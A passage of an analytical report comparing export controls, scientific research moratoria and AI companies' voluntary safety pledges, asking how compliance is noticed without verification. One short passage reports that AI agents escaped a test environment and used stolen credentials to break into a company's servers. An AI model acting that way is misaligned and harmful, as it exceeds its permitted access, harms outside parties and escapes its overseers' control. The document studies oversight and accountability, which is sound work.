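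China has meanwhile begun to retaliate with export controls of its own. It dominates the supply of several critical minerals, and in December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025 it claimed control over foreign trade in some goods containing Chinese materials, then suspended that measure for a year after a deal with President Trump. The older clubs mostly faced buyers that could not retaliate in this way. Now each side can offer to relax its controls if the other does the same, which gives the United States a reason to loosen a rule even if none of its partners has broken it.

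China is also becoming its own supplier. Mills reports that Chinese companies held 41 per cent of the country's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent. The controls probably sped this up by guaranteeing customers for Chinese chipmakers, though Beijing wanted a domestic industry anyway. Market share is a poor measure of how many chips China can make or how good they are. If Chinese chips become good and plentiful enough, American refusals will matter less, and China could start selling to other countries that the United States has turned down.

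## Scientific moratoria: gene splicing, virus research, embryo editing and mirror life

In a research pause, scientists agree not to do certain experiments, and nobody inspects their laboratories to check that they comply. They are restricting themselves, whereas export controls restrict buyers whom the sellers distrust. The scientists who have to hold back are often the ones who most want the results.

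Pauses in scientific research are rare. When flu researchers suspended some of their work in 2012, Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, counted only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, the pause on gene splicing in the 1970s. Grady did not count Congress's earlier bans on federal funding for research on fetuses. Cook-Deegan classes those bans as moratoria in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper written for a US bioethics commission in 1997, but remarks that the word sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban".

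### Why scientists might wait when nobody checks

A scientist who breaks a pause mainly gains credit for getting a result first. To claim it he has to publish, which reveals the breach. In the model described earlier, the chance of detection, p, is therefore close to 1 for anyone who wants quick recognition. A patient cheat could do the experiment quietly and publish after the pause ended, though his students and technicians would know. A company that can sell the result without explaining how it got there is less likely to be caught.

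If a scientist breaks a moratorium, funders can refuse the next grant and journals can reject the paper. Both already judge scientists' work, so they need no new powers, but they have little influence over someone with private money and no need to publish.

A pause is also harder to maintain when more laboratories are able to break it. Suppose each laboratory has a 2 per cent chance of breaking the pause in a given year, independently of the others. With five laboratories, the chance that all of them keep to it that year is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. With a hundred, it is about 13 per cent. The inputs are invented, and real laboratories would not act independently, because they watch each other and one breach would probably lead to more.

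Scientists accept a pause more readily if it has a stated end and leaves them something safer to do in the meantime. A known end date gives states less reason to comply, but it means that scientists racing to be first lose less by waiting. They can also use the time to prepare, as Soviet weapons laboratories did during the nuclear test moratorium.

### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1975

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was working on a project that could have put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a scientist at another laboratory, called him to object. Berg was annoyed but consulted colleagues and dropped the plan.

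By 1973 new methods had made splicing much easier, and scientists at a conference that June asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The academy turned to Berg, whose committee published an open letter in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other involved DNA from animal viruses. The committee asked scientists only to think carefully before splicing other animal DNA into bacteria. According to Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study of the episode's lessons for people worried about AI, the committee kept its list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

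Under the letter's plan, the pause would last until scientists had better assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the work, would set up a committee to write guidelines, and scientists would hold an international meeting early the next year. Berg and colleagues admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

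Several of the eleven signatories led the field, so they were also asking their rivals to stop. Some Europeans were suspicious. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Zurich biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague complain that the Americans were creating a "closed shop". The colleague said the Americans already had some interesting first results and would probably keep exploring them while everybody else waited.

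There is no known case of a scientist breaking the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists "universally observed" it, and Cook-Deegan also knows of no violation during the voluntary phase. But Berg and Singer had helped organise the effort, and nobody was checking laboratories. The best reasons to believe them are that the field was small and that a scientist who cheated would have gained only a few months' lead.

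The promised meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with about 150 participants. Sixteen were journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if their research harmed somebody. Grace reports that his talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day.

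The participants voted overwhelmingly to resume the research under strict rules. The organisers had not wanted a vote because they expected disagreement. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two pioneers of gene splicing, later said the atmosphere had been so unpleasant that people were afraid to vote honestly. If Cohen and Boyer were right, the peer pressure that helped scientists keep the pause also made their agreement look stronger than it was.

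### From a pause to guidelines

The new NIH committee met on the day the conference ended and adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules. The full guidelines followed in July 1976. They banned some experiments and matched each type of permitted experiment to a level of containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and protective clothing.

NIH paid for the vast majority of this research and could withhold funding, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* points out. The earlier moratorium had worked without that threat. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and Grace writes that they did so more strictly than most universities. She attributes this to strong incentives and bigger safety budgets.

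Other countries also wrote rules. Lord Ashby, who chaired a British working party on the subject, wrote to Berg that its members agreed the pause had been valuable (Ashby (1974)). The next summer, the education secretary told Parliament that the working party had recommended a code of practice and a central advisory service (Hansard (1975)). In February 1976, advisers to the European Molecular Biology Organization proposed using the American guidelines throughout Western Europe. European scientists wanted the same rules on both sides of the Atlantic so that neither side would have an advantage.

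Scientists also wrote rules for themselves because they feared politicians would write worse ones. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on gene splicing from 1977 on, but none became law. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium and then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules around Boston ended up helping the biotechnology industry there.

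NIH could revise the guidelines as evidence came in, which would have been harder with a law. The feared hazards did not appear, NIH relaxed the rules within a few years, and by 1995 most of the experiments were unregulated. This flexibility probably helped compliance, because scientists could expect NIH to drop a rule once they had shown it was unnecessary. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would have broken the guidelines more often if they had been more burdensome or scientifically doubtful.

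There were two known breaches. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat gene for insulin with a tool that the NIH committee had approved but the agency's director had not yet certified. He apparently did not understand the difference between approval and certification at first, but learned of it at a laboratory meeting on 4 February. He confirmed on 2 March that the experiment had worked, and destroyed the material on 19 March after his department head had spoken to a senior NIH official.

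The public learned of the breach only at the end of September, from a reporter at *Science*. Investigators at the university and NIH recommended no further action, but a federal judge in a patent case later relied on facts the investigators had missed. The breach posed no real danger, since the tool turned out to be safer than the approved alternatives. But it shows that a funder could know about a breach for months without telling anyone else.

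The other offender, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, broke the rules deliberately. In July 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had to resign as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigation report to many of his funding and research proposals. Cook-Deegan considers the penalty fitting if Cline had acted to improve his reputation, because that is mainly what it damaged. His more serious offence was breaking the rules that protect patients, which, unlike the gene-splicing guidelines, had a legal basis.

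Enforcement could hurt even a scientist who was later cleared. NIH froze Charles Thomas's gene-splicing grants at Harvard for five months because of missing paperwork. He had publicly called the dangers "imaginary", but the people in his laboratory said he had always followed the rules.

### Bird flu: sixty days that lasted a year

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin alarmed other scientists with experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. On 20 January 2012 they and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work. *Science* and *Nature* published the announcement and planned to leave some details out of the two papers reporting the experiments.

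NIH, which had funded both studies through one of its institutes, supported the pause from the start. Its leaders promised that American agencies would also observe the moratorium, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, admitted that 60 days was short but said researchers were worried about an open-ended pause.

The moratorium on modified H5N1 research lasted a year. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that forty of the scientists who had joined it ended it in January 2013 with another letter. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues wrote that some countries had met the aims of the pause and others were close, so scientists could restart in countries that had dealt with the safety questions, without waiting for the rest.

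The United States, the world's largest funder of infectious disease research, was still weeks from finishing its funding rules. Fouchier defended going ahead without it by asking whether the Americans would have waited for the Netherlands (Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*). Fauci replied that his government had no moratorium and would judge each proposal separately, but scientists who depended on American money still had to wait for that judgement.

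Science News reports that only four or five research groups were in the field when the pause began, so most of the 40 signatories probably had no such experiment to stop. That made the pause easier to agree on, but it also means that only a few signatories gave anything up.

### The US funding pause of 2014

In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at its own laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for some virus research. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) put this into effect for projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The government promised to end the pause once it had adopted a new policy.

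Officials then had to decide which projects to stop. NIH first identified 18 that might be affected and asked the scientists in charge whether the pause applied to their work, according to a question-and-answer sheet from HHS, the US health department. The number could change during these discussions, and NIH later let some of the work continue.

Asking scientists about their own projects was practical, since they knew the details, but they may not be the best judges. Berg, Singer and James Watson noticed in the 1970s that colleagues thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. According to Grace's study, Pollack said he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

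The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them. But in May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that again suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written another policy.

Withholding funds gives a government a clear way to enforce a pause on research, but only over people who need its money. This had already happened in the United States with research on in vitro fertilisation, which the federal government mostly refused to fund from the 1970s onwards, and the work moved to private clinics. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the government had given up its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices.

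### Edited embryos and private money

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that later generations inherit the change. Scientists called for a voluntary ban in 2015, after a tool called CRISPR made editing much easier. Some of them had led the effort to restrict gene splicing forty years earlier. *Trust in Science* (2017) recounts that they presented the Asilomar conference as the origin of their own discussions.

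In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited three embryos to make them immune to HIV and had used them to start pregnancies. *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he announced the birth of twin girls at an international summit on genome editing. Other scientists immediately condemned the experiment. *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (Mullin, 2025) reports that the Chinese government charged him with "illegal medical practices" and that he served three years in prison.

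He Jiankui revealed his embryo editing himself because he wanted recognition. But his colleagues abroad could object only after the twins had been born. The voluntary ban carried no punishment beyond disgrace, and he was imprisoned under Chinese law.

Someone who wanted a healthy child or a paying customer more than fame might stay hidden much longer. Cook-Deegan described a possible example in 1997. An advisory board said it had reliable information that doctors working outside federally funded research had started a pregnancy using a technique that replaces some of the genes a child inherits from its mother. Cook-Deegan could not even find out which country it was in.

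The scandal over He Jiankui led to calls for a formal international moratorium. Robert Lechler, president of Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences, agreed that clinical use of heritable editing should stay prohibited, and was pleased that the proposal did not restrict laboratory research or the treatment of existing patients (Academy of Medical Sciences' *President's reaction*). Scientists could therefore keep working on treatments for genetic diseases. But no single funder could turn these calls into rules, as one could with the Berg letter. Countries have their own laws, and Germany had made heritable changes a crime long before CRISPR.

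In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy, led by the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. ISCT (2025) cites a lack of safety evidence and ethical agreement, and the few uses left as other treatments advance. The three bodies' members also have a commercial reason to object, since a scandal over edited babies could damage trust in treatments for patients.

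Start-ups were nevertheless moving towards the clinic. Palmgren's *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (2025) describes two, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, neither of which had said which diseases it would target. A third, Bootstrap Bio, had similar ambitions. That November, the three bodies repeated their call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) and rejected the claim that the technology was ready. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, but Undark (2026) still reported a growing commercial push. Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026) restated the case for waiting at least ten years.

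Companies voluntarily followed the gene-splicing guidelines in the 1970s, but those guidelines let them make and sell their products. A ten-year moratorium would stop an embryo-editing company from selling anything, and a company with private investors may not need public grants or a journal's approval. National laws are a more serious obstacle, unless the company can find a country without such a law.

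### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, so the immune systems and antibiotics that control ordinary bacteria might not work against it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. They said nobody should create them, even with built-in safety features, without compelling evidence that the danger was not real. They also wanted funders to say publicly that they would not support the work (GMWatch reprints the passage). A living mirror microbe was probably at least a decade away.

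Several scientists who now oppose mirror bacteria once hoped to make them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank. It finds agreement among leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe, and says the opportunity exists partly because there is no large benefit to give up. In the early nuclear age, by contrast, governments saw military advantages in the bomb, and some people hoped to use nuclear explosives for digging.

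More than 150 experts discussed the danger of mirror life at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. Particle.news' *Scientists Renew Push to Ban 'Mirror Life' Research After New Warning* reports that the synthetic biologist John Glass has since called for laws against creating mirror organisms, but that institutions have taken mixed positions. Researchers have therefore publicly supported stronger limits than the bodies that could refuse to fund the work.

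The condition for ending this pause puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to proceed. Berg's committee had asked for an assessment of the hazards within months, but this pause has no meeting or deadline for reconsidering it. What evidence would be enough is also unclear, since the most direct test would require making the organism. The scientists may have intended the pause to be this hard to end, given the size of the danger.

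### Which pauses became rules

| Pause | Stated end | Who paid for the work | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Better assessment of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Mostly NIH | Guidelines after seven months, later relaxed |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | 60 days | NIH, for both disputed studies | Work resumed country by country after a year; US funding rules |
| US virus funding, 2014 | A new government policy | US government | Case-by-case review after three years; funding suspended again in 2025 |
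| Heritable embryo editing, 2015 | None agreed; ten years in the 2025 call | Private investors, for the recent start-ups | Breach in 2018; national laws but no common rules |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Compelling evidence that the danger is not real | No major programme known | Calls for laws and for funders to refuse support |

The first three pauses led to rules because an agency that controlled much of the money was willing to write them. The agency could also allow most of the research to continue, so scientists had a reason to help. This approach is harder to apply to embryo editing and mirror life, because their opponents want nobody to take the final step. A funder can stop paying for that step, but keeping everyone else from taking it probably requires laws.

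The stated end date mattered more as a reason to get the work done than as a deadline. The flu researchers' pause held for more than 300 days past its end date. The researchers needed rules that would let them resume without a scandal.

### Did anybody want to go ahead?

A sceptic could explain most of these successes as Downs and colleagues explain high compliance with treaties, by arguing that scientists pause only work they did not much want to do. Mirror life fits this explanation well, because nobody was close to making it and few people expected it to be useful. Most signatories of the bird flu letter probably gave up nothing. Cook-Deegan makes a similar point about heritable gene therapy in the 1980s, when banning it seemed a small sacrifice because nobody could do it safely.

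Gene splicing is the best evidence that scientists can hold back even when they have experiments ready and expect great rewards. By June 1972 Janet Mertz, a student in Berg's laboratory, had made spliced DNA that could have made her the first person to clone a gene. She destroyed it because it might be dangerous (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Cohen and Boyer later cloned genes using DNA that did not come from viruses, and became the legally recognised inventors of the technology.

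Mertz's decision shows what scientists in this field could lose by holding back, but she made it two years before the moratorium, so it is not evidence that the Berg letter changed anyone's behaviour. Grace finds that scientists also had important experiments on hold during the moratorium itself, and European laboratories feared falling further behind. Bird flu is a smaller example, since Fouchier and Kawaoka both had active research programmes and waited a year.

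Scientists did hold back in both cases, but only briefly. Cook-Deegan compares them to racing drivers who "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag", and doubts that they would have accepted a permanent limit on their speed. The 1977 breach supports his view. By then several laboratories were racing to clone valuable genes, and two researchers in San Francisco used the uncertified tool.

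Scientists do, therefore, sometimes give up work they want to do, but no voluntary pause among these five has held back eager, well-funded researchers for longer than about a year. Embryo editing may become the first real test of whether one can. Editing methods have become more precise since 2018, as BioNews' *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes* notes, and some investors now think the time is right. Researchers have more to gain from going first than when scientists made their original promise, while the penalty still depends on where they do the work.

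## How AI pledges made without verification have been kept so far

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Paul Berg's committee had asked biologists for a similar pause in 1974. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk.

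No leading developer agreed. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not yet training GPT-5, so for a while it may have done roughly what the letter asked, for its own reasons. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4. In July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

No company broke the pause proposed in 2023, because none with a large model to train had promised to pause. Several signatories of the Berg letter ran laboratories that would have to stop work, while most people who signed the 2023 letter were asking others to stop. AI developers also had private investors and did not depend on a public funder like NIH.

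Companies and governments have made real promises since then, though few of them are precise enough to test.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, report publicly on what the models could do, and protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. There was no penalty for breaking a promise, and nobody had the job of checking.

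Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

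The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the 17 per cent figure matches the scores it reports for individual companies.

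These scores measure disclosure rather than compliance. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, so a company could keep its promise and still score zero. Evidence is hardest to publish for security, because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies did best on labelling AI-made sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and got the points automatically.

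The vague wording made scoring harder. For example, companies did not define their promise of "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

It is even less clear whether the commitments changed behaviour. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had to advertise anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing business better. Downs and colleagues make the same point about treaties.

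### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, twenty companies made a more demanding promise. Each would set thresholds in advance for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Each would also publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it would do this.

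Publication is the easiest part to check, since anyone can look for the document. By late 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This is the clearest known breach of any AI pledge, and the eight companies faced no obvious consequences even though it was public.

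The frameworks that did appear rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. The company promises that if tests show a model has a particular dangerous ability, it will add specified safeguards before going further. A company could break this promise by releasing a model without the safeguards after it had crossed the threshold. But the company usually sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result, so an outsider would rarely know.

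*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best provision from each of its rivals would have scored 54 per cent.

A company could get a low grade here without breaking its word, because no company promised at Seoul to meet aviation standards. How much the companies left to their own discretion is more useful for judging compliance. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

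Some of these promises now have legal force. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The law gives companies an incentive to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

### Promises that changed after companies made them

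A company can rewrite its framework if it finds it inconvenient. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments.

Companies often failed to point out what they had changed. Where companies published accounts of their revisions, those accounts omitted 30 per cent of the significant changes and only hinted in general terms at another 34 per cent. Companies were less likely to disclose a weakened commitment than a strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. It dropped the number from a later version, while its announcement described the thresholds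 as "sharpened".

The three-quarters figure counts changes without measuring how much each one matters. Some changes may be sensible corrections to rules that companies wrote before they understood their models. Copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did much of the coding, and no human apart from Zhu checked it independently. Two other versions of Claude found a similar share of weakened commitments in a small sample, but they followed the same instructions.

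The most important changes made companies' commitments depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. It dropped that commitment in 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy, and explained at length why it was loosening promises that did not depend on what others did. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, and would have to announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind has also tied its safeguards to what other developers do.

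These clauses resemble the "escalator" clauses of the 1936 naval treaty. The case for them is that a careful company that stopped alone would lose customers to a less careful one, and would probably break its promise under pressure anyway. A conditional promise may therefore be more believable than an absolute one.

But an AI company can't see a rival's safeguards as easily as navies could see each other's battleships. Each company could come to believe that the other had weakened its safeguards first, just as Britain and Germany each believed in 1940 that the other had been first to break restraint on bombing. Retaliation would also have a different effect. A navy that answers a forbidden battleship by building one makes the cheater less secure, while a company that drops its safeguards removes some of its rival's commercial advantage but increases the danger for everyone. Stelling and colleagues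 warn that if companies measure risk relative to their competitors, the whole industry could lower its standards.

### What Washington and Beijing have said about human control

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government had much reason to hand that decision to a machine, so they gave up little by promising not to. The promise also leaves a large gap, because officers could still make the final decision while relying on AI to interpret the warning data and suggest the response.

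The next step was a US proposal, made before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) shows that the two governments then described the outcome differently. The American summary reported an agreement to set up a dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese summary was softer, saying that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control. Lonergan does not consider any of this arms control, because it restrains neither side and has no verification or enforcement. She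 compares it to the Cold War's confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps meant to keep rivals from misreading each other.

If a government promises to report incidents and then stays silent about one, the other side can catch it only by learning of the incident another way. The two would then have to agree that the incident was serious enough to report. An incident that spreads across borders would be hard to hide, but one inside a closed military network might never become known.

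Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) contains only Bessent's account of the understanding, and he gave two versions of it. In one version, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no major military operation should start without a human.

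A drone that chose its own target would break the first version but probably not the second, as long as a commander had ordered the operation. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The wreckage from a strike would not show whether a person had approved it.

### The Paris Call

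On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. They promised to develop common methods for testing advanced models, publish non-sensitive findings, and warn each other of serious incidents. Developers also promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, and to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

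The Paris Declaration's list of signatories has changed. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* gave the first version, with six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and reported that others could still join. The copy in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI appear on both lists.

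The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list. The two countries that lead in AI and some of the largest developers therefore made no promises in Paris, and a signatory worried about falling behind can cite their absence as a reason not to keep its own.

According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The text supports the complaint, since it sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. A company that has not yet published its test results has not broken its pledge, because the pledge gave no date for publishing them.

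### The US testing framework, a voluntary scheme backed by force

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, therefore calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

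A developer that refused to take part could lose the right to sell its model, which would probably cost it far more than a month's delay. Good compliance would therefore show that the threat works, much as American market power made exporters wary of breaking CoCom's rules. It would be weak evidence of how companies treat promises that nobody can enforce.

The government had still not published the framework by mid-October. Conner could not establish which models it covered or whether companies that joined could still share models with foreign governments. If they cannot, Washington would learn more about new models, but testers in other countries would lose access to them. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses the ordinary rulemaking process. Officials could hold back a model for reasons unrelated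 to safety, and the public would have no written standard to judge them by.

### Who would notice a breach

| Pledge | What would clearly break it | Who could see that | Can anyone judge it yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Little, because the wording is loose | Mostly company staff | Only what companies disclosed |
| Seoul commitments, 2024: publish a framework | Publishing nothing | Anyone | Yes; eight of 20 had failed to by late 2025 |
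| Seoul commitments, 2024: stop if the risk is too high | Releasing a model the company knows is over its own threshold | Staff and invited testers | Mostly too vague |
| US-China nuclear statement, 2024 | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | A few officers and officials | No; no breach is publicly known |
| US testing framework, June 2026 | Releasing a covered model without giving access | The US government | Not by the public, because the terms are secret |
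| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Hiding a serious incident | Anyone the incident affects | Too new, and "incident" is undefined |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Having no way to shut a model down | Staff and invited testers | Too new, and most promises have no date |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | Starting a major operation with no human involved | The armed forces concerned | Too new and too vague |

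Only insiders could see most of these breaches. Outsiders can compare published documents, as Zhu did. The Midas Project, a non-profit, does this by logging the edits AI companies make to their policies. Outsiders can also notice when a model harms somebody. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

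OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, so the public learned more than it would have from a company statement alone. But outside testers invited by a company see what that company agrees to show them. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had promised in its framework to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic had committed to roughly yearly outside reviews of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures kept anyone safe.

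Staff know much more than outsiders. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden until Vladimir Pasechnik defected, but an AI researcher who wants to report a broken pledge can change jobs or call a reporter. Confidentiality agreements, company shares and loyalty to colleagues discourage disclosure. Anthropic's framework promised to protect staff who reported violations and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's framework mentioned a policy for whistleblowers but did not promise to protect them from retaliation.

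### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

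The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him it dismissed him for how he did so. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. In a joint letter, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

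Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break an information rule while doing useful safety work. Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable policy or punished people for helping an investigator. Neither account shows that the company broke a safety commitment.

The dismissals could make later breaches harder to discover in either case. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI talked about them has already discouraged open disagreement. As an invented example, suppose 100 employees know of a breach and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If fear halves each person's chance of speaking, the total falls to about 39 per cent. If only ten people know, it is below 10 per cent even without that fear. A company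 may therefore be able to make exposure much less likely by restricting who knows, without threatening anyone.

A month after the dismissals, OpenAI signed the Paris Call, in which developers recognised the importance of "transparent reporting lines that protect internal researchers". The governments that signed it promised secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could let an employee report a breach to officials without going to the press. But the governments gave no date for opening these channels, and the United States, where OpenAI is based, did not sign.

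## What outsiders can see of AI development now, and how far attestation has come

Only insiders could see most breaches of today's AI pledges. Outsiders can still learn a good deal about the equipment, because training the largest models takes rare chips, huge buildings and a lot of electricity. Attestation is meant to show them what the equipment is doing, which is much harder to learn from outside.

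### Factories and data centres

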